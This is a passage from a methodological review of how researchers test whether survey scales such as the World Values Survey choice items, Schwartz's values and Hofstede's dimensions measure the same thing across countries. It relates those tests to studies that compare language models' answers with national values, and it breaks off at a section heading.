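*G* is the number of countries and *N* is the total number of respondents. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, adjusted for sample size, and is best at 0. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with a baseline, marked 0, in which the items are unrelated, and is best at 1. Researchers usually consider a single model's fit good if its CFI is above 0.95 and its RMSEA is below 0.05, though many accept 0.90 and 0.08.

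To compare levels, most researchers use limits that Chen proposed in 2007, based on simulations with two groups. Equality fails if the CFI drops by more than 0.01 and the RMSEA also rises by more than 0.015. For 10 or 20 groups, Rutkowski and Svetina proposed looser limits for the loadings, a CFI drop of 0.02 and an RMSEA rise of 0.03. Accounts of their CFI limit for the intercepts differ. Sokolov gives a drop of 0.02, while Immekus (2021), in *Multigroup CFA and Alignment Approaches for Testing Measurement Invariance*, applied 0.01. Both give an RMSEA rise of 0.01.

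These invented results for the tolerance scale cover 30 countries, with 1,200 people in each. The baseline model has a chi-square of 40,180 with 180 degrees of freedom.

| Model | Chi-square | df | CFI | RMSEA | Change in CFI | Change in RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 180 | 60 | 0.997 | 0.041 | | |
| Metric | 547 | 147 | 0.990 | 0.048 | −0.007 | +0.007 |
| Scalar | 3,034 | 234 | 0.930 | 0.100 | −0.060 | +0.052 |

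The configural model fits well, so one construct reasonably accounts for the four items in these countries. Requiring equal loadings raises chi-square by 367 for 87 extra degrees of freedom, so a chi-square test would reject metric invariance. But the CFI falls and the RMSEA rises by only 0.007 each, which is within even Chen's limits, so metric invariance passes by those criteria. Requiring equal intercepts worsens the fit far more, lowering the CFI by 0.060, three times the loosest limit above, and raising the RMSEA by 0.052. Researchers could therefore compare how tolerance relates to age in these countries, but could not rank the countries by tolerance or determine which country's level of tolerance a language model's answers match.

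This pattern is common. For example, *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) found that loadings were generally comparable between Black and White Americans in four surveys from 2008 and 2016, but Black and White respondents with the same attitude used the answer options differently.

Some results are less clear-cut. Immekus tested a five-item scale of anxiety about schoolwork on 237,241 students from 35 countries, split by gender into 70 groups. Between the metric and scalar models, the CFI changed by 0.021 and the RMSEA by 0.016, so the scale narrowly fails Chen's limits. In conference slides, Sokolov (2019) proposed a CFI drop of 0.02 as the limit for many groups, which the anxiety scale would exceed by 0.001. Sokolov set this limit near the worst 2.5% of results from simulated data with full invariance, averaged over different set-ups.

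Those simulations used one construct, four items with four answer options, and 10, 30 or 50 countries. The CFI usually separated full invariance from large violations, but sometimes missed small ones. Model faults unrelated to invariance also affected it. For example, when the model left out two links between items, such as those caused by similar wording, fully invariant data from ten countries gave a scalar CFI of only 0.95. The RMSEA did worse, typically exceeding 0.05 on invariant data when the model had such faults. A bad result can therefore mean that the model of the scale is wrong in every country.

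Sokolov concluded that no set of limits would suit all cases and that researchers should use the proposed ones with great caution. Alternatively, they can derive limits for the specific model they are studying. In *Evaluating model fit of measurement models in confirmatory factor analysis*, Goretzko et al. (2023) applied this approach to published studies.

### Answers in ordered categories

The model so far treats answers as points on a continuous scale, which is doubtful for a question with four options from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly". The alternative is to assume that each person has an unobserved continuous response, which *thresholds* divide into the available options. With thresholds at −0.8, 0 and 0.8, a person whose response is 0.3 picks the third option. Scalar invariance then requires equal thresholds across countries instead of equal intercepts.

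Thresholds can show differences between countries that a single intercept would hide. Suppose the continuous responses in two countries follow the same normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the lower thresholds are equal, but the top threshold is 0.8 in the first country and 0.2 in the second. About 21% of people in the first country and 42% in the second would choose "agree strongly", even though attitudes in the two countries are the same. This could happen if "strongly" were translated with a weaker word in the second country.

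The limits also change with weighted least squares, a common way to estimate such models. According to Sokolov, Rutkowski and Svetina proposed a maximum CFI drop of 0.004 at either step for this method. An analyst who uses the usual limit of 0.01 would pass scales that should fail. Leitgöb and colleagues consider it acceptable to treat items with five or more options as continuous if the answers are not severely skewed. The choice items have ten options, but the skew can be severe in countries where most people answer "never justifiable".

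### Freeing some of the items

Full scalar invariance rarely holds across dozens of countries, so researchers often settle for *partial invariance*. They hold loadings and intercepts equal across countries for some items and let the others vary. They choose which equality constraints to drop using modification indices, which estimate how much chi-square would fall if a single constraint were dropped.

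In the tolerance example, suppose the analyst frees the intercepts for abortion and homosexuality but keeps those for divorce and premarital sex equal across countries. Chi-square is then 856 with 176 degrees of freedom, the CFI is 0.983, and the RMSEA is 0.057. Compared with the metric model, the CFI has dropped by 0.007 and the RMSEA has risen by 0.009, so the partial model passes. The analyst can estimate construct means again, but the comparison of levels depends on the questions about divorce and premarital sex.

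A common rule requires at least two items per construct to have equal loadings and intercepts across countries. A stricter rule requires this of half the items, or five on a ten-item scale. The evidence on the two-item rule is mixed. Leitgöb and colleagues cite studies that found it insufficient, but also a 2019 simulation by Pokropek, Davidov and Schmidt in which partial invariance was sufficient under various conditions and did as well as newer methods.

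More items also make it easier to find two that match. In *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014) give this as the reason a 40-item values questionnaire did better than a 21-item version in Poland and Germany. A long search can turn up a matching pair by chance, especially if the analyst frees one item after another until the model fits. Two items that agree with each other may also share a translation fault.

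Independent reasons for trusting the anchor items would help. In the study of authoritarianism scales, the researchers picked four anchor items that they expected to work the same way in both groups, and cited similar patterns of variance as support. This is weak support for comparing means, because shifting everyone's answers in one group by the same amount changes that group's mean but not its variance.

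Even partial invariance can fail when there are many groups. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* tested 90 combinations of country and survey year, and would have had to drop almost two thirds of them to establish partial invariance. Results like this have encouraged methods that do not require any two countries to match exactly.

### Letting every item differ a little

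Freeing an item lets it differ by any amount, while the remaining items cannot differ at all. Bayesian approximate invariance takes a middle course and lets every loading and intercept differ slightly. The analyst starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that states in advance how large the differences are likely to be. For the intercept of item *j* in countries *g* and *h*, it might be

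$$\tau_{jg}-\tau_{jh}\sim N(0,\;0.01)$$

A variance of 0.01 means a standard deviation of 0.1, so the analyst expects 95% of differences to lie between about -0.2 and 0.2. The model combines this expectation with the data. A variance of zero would require exact equality, and a very large one would amount to the configural model.

The results depend heavily on the variance. Early simulations suggested that a variance of 0.05, which allows differences of up to about 0.44, was harmless. The study of democracy attitudes reports that later simulations found that ranking countries accurately may require a variance of 0.005 to 0.01. Analysts fit several models with different variances and compare them on measures such as the deviance information criterion, where lower is better.

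That study also shows how the method can fail. Its analyst tried five variances from 0.001 to 0.1 on the liberal items, and the fit kept improving up to 0.1, the loosest. Differences of that size are too large to count as approximate equality. This model's country means also correlated much less with the simple averages than the means from other methods did.

Cieciuch and colleagues had more success with 19 narrowly defined values in eight countries, including Finland, Israel and Poland. The exact test had found scalar invariance for only 10 of the values, while the approximate test found it for all 19 in the same data. A test that allows more difference will naturally pass more scales, so this result doesn't by itself show that the exact test was needlessly strict, though the researchers lean toward that view. The country samples were also small, between 201 and 547 volunteers, and the prior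 has more influence on the result when there is less data.

The method works best when differences are small and cancel out across items and countries. If one country has a very different intercept, the prior pulls it towards the average and distorts the estimates for the other countries. This matters when comparing regions, because a fault common to all Arabic versions of a questionnaire would not cancel out across Arabic-speaking countries. Leitgöb and colleagues also warn that even when a model fits well, the choice of prior can change the ranking of countries.

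A related approach treats each country's intercepts and loadings as random draws from a distribution and estimates how widely they vary. It needs at least 30 to 50 countries, but it lets the researcher test whether a feature of countries, such as level of development, accounts for the differences.

### The alignment method

Alignment, which Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén introduced in 2014, starts from the configural model. Every country has its own loadings and intercepts, and the construct has mean 0 and variance 1 everywhere. Give country *g* a different construct mean κ and variance ψ, and the following changes keep the fit exactly the same:

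$$\lambda_{jg}=\frac{\lambda_{jg,0}}{\sqrt{\psi_g}}\qquad\qquad \tau_{jg}=\tau_{jg,0}-\lambda_{jg}\,\kappa_g$$

The subscript 0 marks the configural estimates. This is the same freedom that allowed us to add any number to a country's construct mean and make up for it in the intercepts. Alignment resolves it by choosing the means and variances that minimise the total difference between countries:

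$$F=\sum_j\sum_{g<h}\sqrt{N_gN_h}\,\Big[f(\lambda_{jg}-\lambda_{jh})+f(\tau_{jg}-\tau_{jh})\Big],\qquad f(x)=\sqrt[4]{x^2+\varepsilon}$$

*N* is the number of respondents in a country, and ε is a small number, such as 0.0001, that makes the calculation easier. Because ε is so small, the loss *f* is close to the square root of the difference.

Because alignment minimises the sum of the square roots of the differences, it favours a few large differences over many middling ones. In the earlier example, the intercepts of the five items depart from the reference by 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. With the correct construct mean, the square roots of these departures add up to 1.67. If the mean is raised by 0.28, all five items depart from the reference, by −0.28, −0.28, −0.28, 0.32 and 0.52, and the square roots of their sizes add up to 2.87. Alignment therefore selects the correct mean and identifies the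 last two items as the ones that differ. Minimising the sum of squared differences would favour the shifted mean, where the total is 0.61, over the correct one, where it is 1.00.

If three of the five items are too high by 0.6 and the other two are sound, the total is 2.32 with the correct mean but 1.55 with a mean that is 0.6 too high. Because alignment favors the smaller total, it would treat the three faulty items as the sound ones. Muthén and Asparouhov (2014) acknowledge this problem in *IRT studies of many groups*.

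Ouyang and colleagues identify another limitation, for a version of alignment that uses absolute differences. This version requires most pairs of countries to match on an item, which is a stricter condition than most countries being free of faults. If an item is faulty by different amounts in three of ten countries, the other seven are free of faults, but 24 of the 45 pairs differ.

Alignment is attractive because it can handle many groups in a single analysis, without a long search for items to free. *Investigating the Applicability of Alignment* reports that researchers have used it on 92 groups at once. Rudnev (2019), in *Alignment method for measurement invariance*, describes five steps: finding an acceptable configural model, running a "free" alignment that estimates every country's mean, running a "fixed" alignment that sets one country's mean to zero, reading the output, and checking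 the result by simulation. The free alignment often gives unstable estimates, in which case analysts usually choose the country whose mean was closest to zero as the reference for the fixed one.

Alignment fits exactly as well as the configural model, so researchers cannot use poor fit to detect that the aligned means are wrong. They instead count how many loadings and intercepts still differ significantly between countries after alignment. Muthén and Asparouhov suggest trusting the result if no more than about 25% do. Others set the limit at 20% or 29%.

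Their own example shows a weakness of this rule. They aligned 17 test questions on civic knowledge for 14 countries, each surveyed in 1999 and 2009. After alignment, 33% of thresholds and 11% of loadings still differed. The average was 22%, so the result passed, even though a country's mean depends mainly on the thresholds. Immekus cites a further criticism, that the rule ignores how large the differences are and which countries they occur in.

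When the share is above the limit, the usual advice is to run a simulation. The analyst generates artificial data from the aligned estimates, aligns these data, and correlates the recovered country means with those used to generate the data. The means count as reliable if the correlation is at least 0.98. The correlation was 0.996 for the civic knowledge data and also exceeded 0.98 for the liberal notion of democracy, despite the many unequal intercepts in the latter.

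This check is limited because the simulation treats the aligned estimates as the truth. It shows whether alignment would find the same solution in new samples, not whether that solution is correct. If alignment wrongly classified three faulty items as sound, the artificial data would contain the same error and the correlation could still be near 1.

Some researchers also require a high R². *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* accepted an alignment only if the share of differing parameters was acceptable and R² was above 0.90. R² is the share of the variation in the configural loadings or intercepts that differences in construct means and variances can explain. It can be high just because countries differ a lot on the construct. In the democracy study, R² was close to 1 for the intercepts that differed most often.

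### Sorting countries into clusters

The Bayesian and alignment methods both assume that most countries share one way of answering and a few depart from it. If Protestant Europe has one pattern and the Arab world another, there may be no common pattern to recover. Leitgöb and colleagues warn that under both methods the largest bloc would then become the norm and the rest would appear as outliers. In a survey with many European countries, that could build a Western reference point into the measurement.

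Mixture multigroup factor analysis instead finds the blocs by sorting countries into clusters. For example, it can hold loadings and intercepts equal within each cluster but let them differ between clusters. Differences in construct means do not affect the sorting, so a tolerant and an intolerant country can share a cluster if the items work alike in both. The analyst has to choose the number of clusters, because with too few, countries in the same cluster may not be comparable, and with too many, comparable countries will be separated. Countries may also group differently by loadings than by intercepts, in which case it is better to sort them by loadings first and then by intercepts within each cluster.

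A simpler tool, Rudnev's Measurement Invariance Explorer, tests every pair of countries and draws the results as a network. A line joins two countries if, for instance, the CFI drops by less than 0.01 from their metric model to their scalar model. The network helps reveal patterns, but it does not show which items cause non-invariance.

Clustering only allows comparisons of means within a cluster. If Finland and Sweden fall into one cluster and Jordan and Egypt into another, a researcher can test whether a language model is closer to Finns or Swedes, but not whether it is closer to Finns or Jordanians, which is the kind of comparison studies of Western bias usually need.

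### Testing one item at a time

Educational testing has its own tradition for the same problem. Buchholz and Hartig (2019), in *Comparing attitudes across groups*, list "lack of item bias" and "absence of differential item functioning" as other names for measurement invariance. Instead of asking how well a whole scale fits, researchers in this tradition usually test each item. They work with *item response theory*, which models the probability of each answer. For a yes-or-no question, a common model is

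$$P(\text{yes})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where θ is the person's position on the construct. The discrimination *a* plays the part of the loading. The difficulty *b* is the position at which half of people say yes, and it equals the threshold divided by the loading.

If *a* is 1 in both countries, but *b* is 0 in country A and 1 in country B, people at position 0 have a 50% probability of saying yes in A and 27% in B. A difference in *b* alone is called *uniform* differential item functioning, because people in B are less likely to say yes at every position. If *a* differs, the size of the gap changes along the scale and its direction may reverse, which is called *non-uniform* differential item functioning.

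In a likelihood-ratio test, the analyst fits the model once with equal *a* and *b* for an item and once with separate values for each country, then checks whether the separate values improve the fit by more than chance would. Another approach adds country directly to the factor model:

$$x_j=\tau_j+\lambda_j\,\theta+\beta_j\,\text{country}+\text{error}$$

where *country* is 0 for A and 1 for B. The construct mean can also differ between the countries, so β measures the difference in answers between people with the same attitude. A β of −1 on the divorce question would mean that people in B answer one point lower than equally tolerant people in A. This model needs smaller samples than a full multi-group analysis. But it assumes equal loadings, so in its basic form it misses non-uniform differences, and a good fit does not show that the loadings are equal.

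Researchers can use item tests to identify which question to inspect, which they cannot do from a drop in the CFI for the whole scale. But these tests also require an anchor or the assumption that most items are sound.

Pairwise comparisons also scale badly, because 50 countries give 1,225 pairs to compare for each item. At the usual 5% significance level, about 61 of these comparisons would look significant even if the item worked identically everywhere. Muthén and Asparouhov make the number of comparisons a main argument for alignment, though they also develop Mplus, the commercial program that first offered it. The method of Ouyang and colleagues avoids comparing pairs by estimating the country means and how far each item departs in each country in a single analysis.

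## What the tests have found in the main values surveys

Survey researchers have applied these tests to many of the scales used in the model comparisons. The results vary widely between scales, even within one questionnaire. Several scales reach metric invariance, and a few do not measure a single construct. Comparing means requires scalar invariance, and none of the scales below has passed an exact test of it across a wide range of countries.

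### The cultural map and emancipative values

For the cultural map, later papers usually cite a test by Alemán and Woods (2016), who used all World Values Survey data from 1981 to 2014. They examined the map's two axes and two newer dimensions that Welzel proposed, secular values and emancipative values. *The Index of Emancipative Values* (Sokolov, 2018) reports that they found these orientations mostly not comparable "except among a small number of Western post-industrial societies". Wightman and colleagues take this to mean that even configural and metric invariance fail outside those societies, which would rule out comparing correlations as well as means.

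The evidence for emancipative values is narrower than that conclusion suggests. Alemán and Woods could not get their model to converge for all 98 countries at once, so they compared Welzel's cultural zones instead and published results for only four of the ten. Three of these were Western: the "New West" of English-speaking settler countries, the mostly Catholic "Old West" and the mostly Protestant "Reformed West". The fourth was sub-Saharan Africa. In three of the four, a single country represented the whole zone. They also tested a reduced version of the index, with eleven of its twelve items and two of its four components. The test does not show how the index works in the Middle East, Asia or Latin America.

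Sokolov extended the test to all ten zones. The index of emancipative values has four components with three items each. *Autonomy* measures whether respondents think children should learn independence and imagination rather than obedience. *Choice* consists of the three choice items. *Equality* measures whether respondents think men should come before women in education, jobs and politics, and *voice* measures how much priority they give to free speech and to having more say in government and at work.

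*The Index of Emancipative Values* first pooled more than 300,000 respondents from 99 countries in the third to sixth waves (1995–2014). The RMSEA was below 0.05, but the paper's supplement cites simulations in which that limit almost never rejected even badly wrong models once samples exceeded 800 people. The CFI indicated a worse fit. It stayed below 0.95 in the pooled data and in every wave, and passed 0.90 only in the pooled data and the fifth wave.

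The results by zone were clearer. Using the sixth wave (2010–2014), Sokolov found at least one item in every zone with a loading below 0.3, and some loadings were negative. In several zones, the model converged only after he left items out. In three Western zones, he dropped the statement that men should have priority when jobs are scarce. He dropped the free speech item in five zones, and it loaded weakly in two more, so it worked in only three of the ten. The index therefore fails configural invariance, and the result was the same in earlier waves.

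The method may explain part of this failure. For autonomy and voice, people pick or rank priorities, so choosing one leaves less room for the others, and ordinary factor analysis is poorly suited to such answers. But the equality items, which are agree-or-disagree statements, also failed.

The voice items overlap with the older *postmaterialism* index, one of the ten measures used to build the cultural map. *Global attitude measurement* (1998) tested that index with a Rasch model, an item response model in which every item has the same discrimination. A single trait did not account for the answers, and some items remained biased after controlling for gender, education, age and country. Ippel, Gelissen and Moors (2014) later used a method designed for ranked answers. According to Sokolov's supplement, they still found no invariance across ten countries. All ten were in Western Europe, the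 region where Alemán and Woods thought comparison was safest.

### The choice items

Sokolov considers choice the one component of emancipative values that researchers can compare across countries. All three of its items loaded strongly in every zone, but on the exact test the fit worsened by far more than any published limit allows. The configural model fits perfectly because there are only three items. Requiring equal loadings across the ten zones lowered the CFI to 0.911 and raised the RMSEA from 0 to 0.126. Requiring equal intercepts as well lowered the CFI to 0.557 and raised the RMSEA to 0.199.

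The favourable result comes from Bayesian approximate invariance, where the model fitted acceptably with a prior variance of 0.01 for differences between zones. Sokolov judged fit mainly by the *posterior predictive p-value*, the share of data sets simulated from the model that fit it worse than the real data do. A value near 0.5 is ideal, and one near zero means the model is wrong.

To fix the scale, he had to choose one item as an anchor and set its loading and intercept to the same values in every zone. He chose the divorce question. When he used the abortion question instead, the p-value was a marginal 0.031, and with the homosexuality question it was zero, a clear failure. All three versions passed only after he raised the prior variance to 0.05. He takes this as evidence that the general conclusion is reliable. A more cautious reading is that, with the smaller prior variance, the conclusion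 depends on assuming that the divorce question works the same way in every zone.

He then tested the items across countries, one wave at a time, with the looser variance of 0.05. Waves one, two, three and five passed, wave six had mixed results, and wave four failed. When he freed the homosexuality item, wave six passed but wave four still failed.

The fit was worst in Algeria, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia in wave four, and in Bahrain, Jordan, Lebanon, Morocco, Pakistan and Palestine in wave six. All of these countries have Muslim majorities. Leaving them out made the fit acceptable in wave four and considerably better in wave six. In most of them, attitudes to homosexuality had an unusually low loading, so they were only weakly related to views on divorce and abortion.

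Sokolov's explanation is religious law, which treats homosexuality as a crime but allows abortion and divorce under some conditions. On this view, the questionnaire is working properly, and people in these countries do not see the three issues as one. He also considers respondents who privately think homosexuality can be justified but answer "never" under social pressure. He argues that such answers should not distort a country's average much, because tolerance there really is low. This argument is partly circular, because surveys are a main source of evidence for low tolerance. Some loadings may also be low because nearly everyone gives the lowest answer, which leaves little variation to correlate with other answers.

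Simple country averages on the choice items correlated with the adjusted means from the Bayesian model at between 0.905 and 0.935 in waves three, five and six, and at 0.817 in wave four. The simple averages also seemed too high for countries at both ends of the scale and too low for those in the middle.

The country-level tests of the choice items used a prior variance of 0.05, but later research suggests that accurate rankings may require 0.005 to 0.01. By that standard, nobody has yet shown that these items rank individual countries correctly, although the comparison between broad zones did pass at 0.01 with the divorce question as anchor.

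### Democracy, religion and personality

Of the two scales about the meaning of democracy in the sixth wave, only the liberal one got past the configural step. Sokolov (2021), in *Comparability of Formative Measures*, summarizes the result for the liberal scale as configural and partial metric invariance but not scalar invariance. The full article, *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, however, calls the evidence for partial metric invariance contradictory.

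Such a scale can go wrong when people interpret an item differently. One of the three authoritarian items asks whether it is essential to democracy that "people obey their rulers". People who agree may be thinking of the rule of law or of a strongman. Sokolov points out that no democracy could survive if its citizens refused to obey government decrees. The item had the weakest loading of the three on the authoritarian construct and also loaded on the liberal one, at 0.234.

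In simulations for the liberal scale, alignment recovered country means well but was less accurate for the spread of opinion within countries. With 2,000 respondents per country, the correlation between the true and recovered variances was 0.82, and with 500 it was effectively zero. Most of the problem came from Kuwait and Haiti. Agreement scores that compare whole distributions depend on this spread, so recovering the means well does not guarantee that these scores are reliable.

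The World Values Survey also has questions on support for democracy. According to *What Societies Are Polarized About*, earlier tests found these only partly comparable, and not across all countries.

Remizova, Rudnev and Davidov (2024) tested religiosity in the sixth wave with multi-group factor analysis and alignment. Their theoretical model was not invariant across all countries, so they proposed four models, each for a different group of countries, with some countries in more than one group. These models are useful for comparing countries within a group, but they don't provide a common scale for the whole world.

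The sixth wave was also the first to include a short test of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. Items meant to measure the same trait should correlate positively once they are scored in the same direction. In *Problems with the Big Five assessment in the World Values Survey*, Ludeke and Larsen (2017) found that they correlated negatively about as often as not, sometimes strongly. A scale with this problem fails even before anyone tests whether its loadings are equal across countries. Ludeke and Larsen found no single cause or straightforward fix, though others have suggested coding errors, translation errors and a habit of agreeing with every statement.

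The short format itself may work less well in some countries than in others. *Comparison of the inter-item correlations of the Big Five Inventory-10 (BFI-10)* examined responses to a ten-item personality test from 10,560 people in 28 countries. For conscientiousness, extraversion and emotional stability, the items for each trait correlated less strongly with each other in non-Western countries than in Western ones.

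### Schwartz's values in the European Social Survey

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values, among them security, tradition, achievement and benevolence. He arranged them in a circle so that neighbours, such as power and achievement, have similar motives and values on opposite sides conflict. The European Social Survey measures these values with 21 short portraits of a person. One portrait describes somebody who likes "to do things in her own original way". Respondents rate how much like them each person is on a six-point scale. Each value has two portraits, except universalism, which has three.

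Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, tested the first round, with 39,596 people in 20 countries in 2002 and 2003. All items loaded at 0.4 or higher in every country. In each country, at least two pairs of the ten values correlated so strongly that the model could not separate them, which left between five and eight distinct values. To get a single model for all countries, the researchers merged power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence. They also let a few items load on a second value.

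This model of seven values had a CFI of 0.91. Requiring equal loadings made almost no difference, but requiring equal intercepts lowered the CFI to 0.82. The scale therefore reached metric but not scalar invariance, so its scores cannot be used to rank all 20 countries on, for example, how much people value security.

Some pairs of countries could still be compared. For Denmark and Spain, the researchers reached partial scalar invariance by letting five intercepts differ. Spaniards then scored 0.91 points higher than Danes on the importance of security, and Danes scored 0.40 points higher on hedonism. Danes and Belgians were also comparable on all seven values, but Belgians and Spaniards on only five. Two countries that are each comparable with a third may therefore not be fully comparable with each other, because each pair may rely on different sound items.

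The model did worse in the second round, which covered 47,537 people in 25 countries in 2004 and 2005. Davidov (2008), in *A Cross-Country and Cross-Time Comparison of the Human Values Measurements*, found that it failed the test of configural invariance. In 11 countries, including Great Britain, Greece, Spain, Turkey and Ukraine, at least one more pair of values merged. The remaining 14 countries, mostly in northern and western Europe, passed the configural and metric tests but failed the scalar one.

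Davidov reports RMSEA values of 0.013, 0.014 and 0.019 for the configural, metric and scalar models. These figures leave out the number of countries, *G*, from the formula given earlier, which makes the scalar model's fit look excellent. Including *G* raises them to about 0.050, 0.051 and 0.070. The increase from the metric to the scalar model then exceeds even Chen's limit, consistent with the fall in CFI from 0.903 to 0.794.

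Eight countries that had fitted the seven-value model in the first round no longer did so two years later. Davidov calls this surprising, and it means that a country that fits the model in one round may not fit it in the next. He did establish scalar invariance between the two rounds within each of the 19 countries that took part in both, although ten of them needed changes to the model. Researchers therefore have firmer grounds for comparing a country with itself across these rounds than for comparing it with other countries.

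### The revised questionnaire in 49 groups

Two or three items provide little information about each value. Schwartz has since divided his circle of values into 19 narrower ones and written a 57-item questionnaire with three items for each.

Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) tested it on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, using 32 language versions. Native speakers translated each version and then back into English, and Schwartz commented on the results until he was satisfied. The researchers fitted a separate model for each quarter of the circle. The CFI values are below, next to those for the scales already discussed.

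| Scale and groups | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice items, 10 cultural zones | 1.000 | 0.911 | 0.557 |
| 21 items, 20 European Social Survey countries | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 21 items, 14 European Social Survey countries | 0.914 | 0.903 | 0.794 |
| Revised: self-transcendence, 49 groups | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.877 |
| Revised: openness to change, 49 groups | 0.941 | 0.930 | 0.823 |
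| Revised: conservation, 49 groups | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.865 |
| Revised: self-enhancement, 49 groups | 0.941 | 0.923 | 0.803 |

For every Schwartz scale, the model keeps most of its fit when loadings are held equal across countries but loses a good deal when intercepts are held equal too. Three of the four groups of values in the revised questionnaire reached metric invariance. The fourth, self-enhancement, which covers power and achievement, failed because its RMSEA was too high from the start. It came close to metric invariance once the model allowed for two pairs of similarly worded items.

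Sokolov recommends the choice items as a benchmark for comparing countries, yet they lose far more fit than any of the Schwartz scales. CFI values are only roughly comparable between models of such different sizes, but the contrast suggests that the choice items have a good reputation in large part because they were judged by the more lenient test.

The model for self-enhancement fitted worst in the Philippines, in Ghana and among Arab Israelis. Across the 49 groups, its fit, measured by CFI, correlated at 0.55 with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that people facing scarcity may distinguish less between kinds of self-interest. The scale works less well in poorer societies, and a regional pattern like this would not average out in a comparison of rich and poor countries.

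Most of the samples were also convenience samples, and they differed widely. The average age was 20 in the Vietnamese sample and 44 in the American one, so some of the differences in how items work could reflect age or education. Schwartz and Cieciuch decline to publish country norms because scalar invariance failed, but they think metric invariance allows comparisons of value hierarchies, the order in which a culture ranks the 19 values. This seems too generous, because that order also depends on the items' intercepts. If a translation makes the tradition items easier to endorse, tradition will move up the country's ranking.

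More flexible methods have given better results here too, as in the eight-country test by Cieciuch and colleagues. According to Sokolov's supplement, other researchers found approximate invariance in the European Social Survey for universalism and for attitudes towards immigration.

### Hofstede's questionnaire

Hofstede's dimensions describe countries, so a factor model of individual answers is not the natural test. The equivalent check asks whether items belonging to one dimension rise and fall together from country to country. Researchers measure this with Cronbach's alpha. For *k* standardised items with an average correlation of *r̄*, it is

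$$\alpha=\frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

A common rule of thumb asks for at least 0.70. With four items, that requires an average correlation of about 0.37.

Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, collected answers to the 2013 version of the questionnaire from 22,863 people in 57 countries, most of them students. They tested three of the six dimensions. Alpha was 0.04 for individualism, 0.31 for indulgence and −0.71 for power distance, which by the formula correspond to average correlations between items of about 0.01, 0.10 and −0.12. At the level of countries, the four items on power distance have almost nothing in common. They include how often subordinates fear to contradict their boss and how important it is to have a boss one can respect.

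Spector and colleagues had already found poor and sometimes negative alphas in 23 countries with the 1994 version. Hofstede replied that the validity of the country scores was well established, so the scales must be reliable too, and that poorly matched samples might explain the low alphas. Gerlach and Eriksson therefore repeated their analysis with 8,620 female students aged 18 to 28. The results barely improved, with alphas of 0.13, 0.37 and −0.34.

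They also checked Hofstede's claim about validity by comparing their country scores with the official ones. The correlations were 0.23 for individualism, 0.17 for power distance and 0.28 for indulgence, and they considered anything below 0.40 inadequate. The official scores for individualism and power distance come largely from Hofstede's original 1980 study, in which the scales were internally consistent, with alphas of 0.77 and 0.84. Cultures may have changed since then, or the revised questions may measure something else. Either way, people answering today's questionnaire do not reproduce the official scores, so it is hard to count it as a flaw when a language model doesn't either.

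### Newer survey waves

None of these tests used the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which nearly all the model studies rely on. Results from the sixth wave are a reasonable guide because many of the questions are the same, but they may not hold for the seventh. The choice items passed in some waves and failed in others, and Davidov found that the pattern changed within two years.

The closest recent evidence comes from the European Values Study of 2017, the European partner of that wave. Lomazzi, Reinl and Seddig (2026), in *Context Matters*, tested its questions on global solidarity, which ask how concerned people are about groups such as Europeans and immigrants. Invariance was difficult to reach even across 21 member states of the European Union. The researchers attribute part of the problem to how people understand "Europeans" and to differing views on how a country should treat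 immigrants. The number of immigrants arriving also mattered, so concern for immigrants may mean something different where many have recently arrived than where few have.

*What Societies Are Polarized About*, also from 2026, suggests how large the instrument's effect can be. Two survey programmes placed the same country's population up to 1.04 standard deviations apart. When one programme repeated its own questions in consecutive waves, the results differed by only 0.02 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. The comparison is inexact because it sets a maximum against an average, and because different programmes do not always ask about quite the same thing. But a gap of one standard deviation is as large as many differences between countries that researchers interpret as cultural.

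### Scale by scale

The validity of the World Values Survey depends on the scale. The same interviews in the sixth wave produced a liberal democracy scale that supports rough comparisons of means across countries and a personality scale that supports none. A verdict on a scale also holds only for the countries and the wave that researchers tested.

| Scale | Level reached | Where it breaks | What it permits |
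|---|---|---|---|
| Axes of the cultural map | Mostly not comparable | Outside a few Western post-industrial societies | Comparisons among those societies, with care |
| Emancipative values, 12 items | Below configural | Every zone has at least one weak item | No comparison of the whole index as a reflective scale |
| Choice items | Approximate scalar in most waves; fails the exact metric test | Homosexuality item in several Muslim-majority countries | Cautious comparison of means, less secure for those countries |
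| Postmaterialism index | Not a single dimension | Even within Western Europe | No comparison of means |
| Liberal notion of democracy | Configural; partial metric at best | Intercepts | Approximate means from alignment |
| Authoritarian notion of democracy | Below configural | Loadings change sign | No comparison as a reflective scale |
| Religiosity | No single model fits all countries | Between groups of countries | Comparisons within four overlapping groups |
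| Short Big Five scale, wave six | Below configural | Items of one trait correlate negatively | None |
| Schwartz, 21 items | Metric for seven values, in 20 countries in round one and 14 in round two | Intercepts; in round two, values merge in 11 countries | Correlations with other variables; means for some pairs of countries |
| Schwartz, 57 items | Metric, except for self-enhancement | Intercepts; self-enhancement in poorer societies | Correlations with other variables |
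| Hofstede's 2013 questionnaire | Poor consistency at country level | All three dimensions tested | No reliable country scores on those dimensions |

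## Deciding what to do when a scale fails the test

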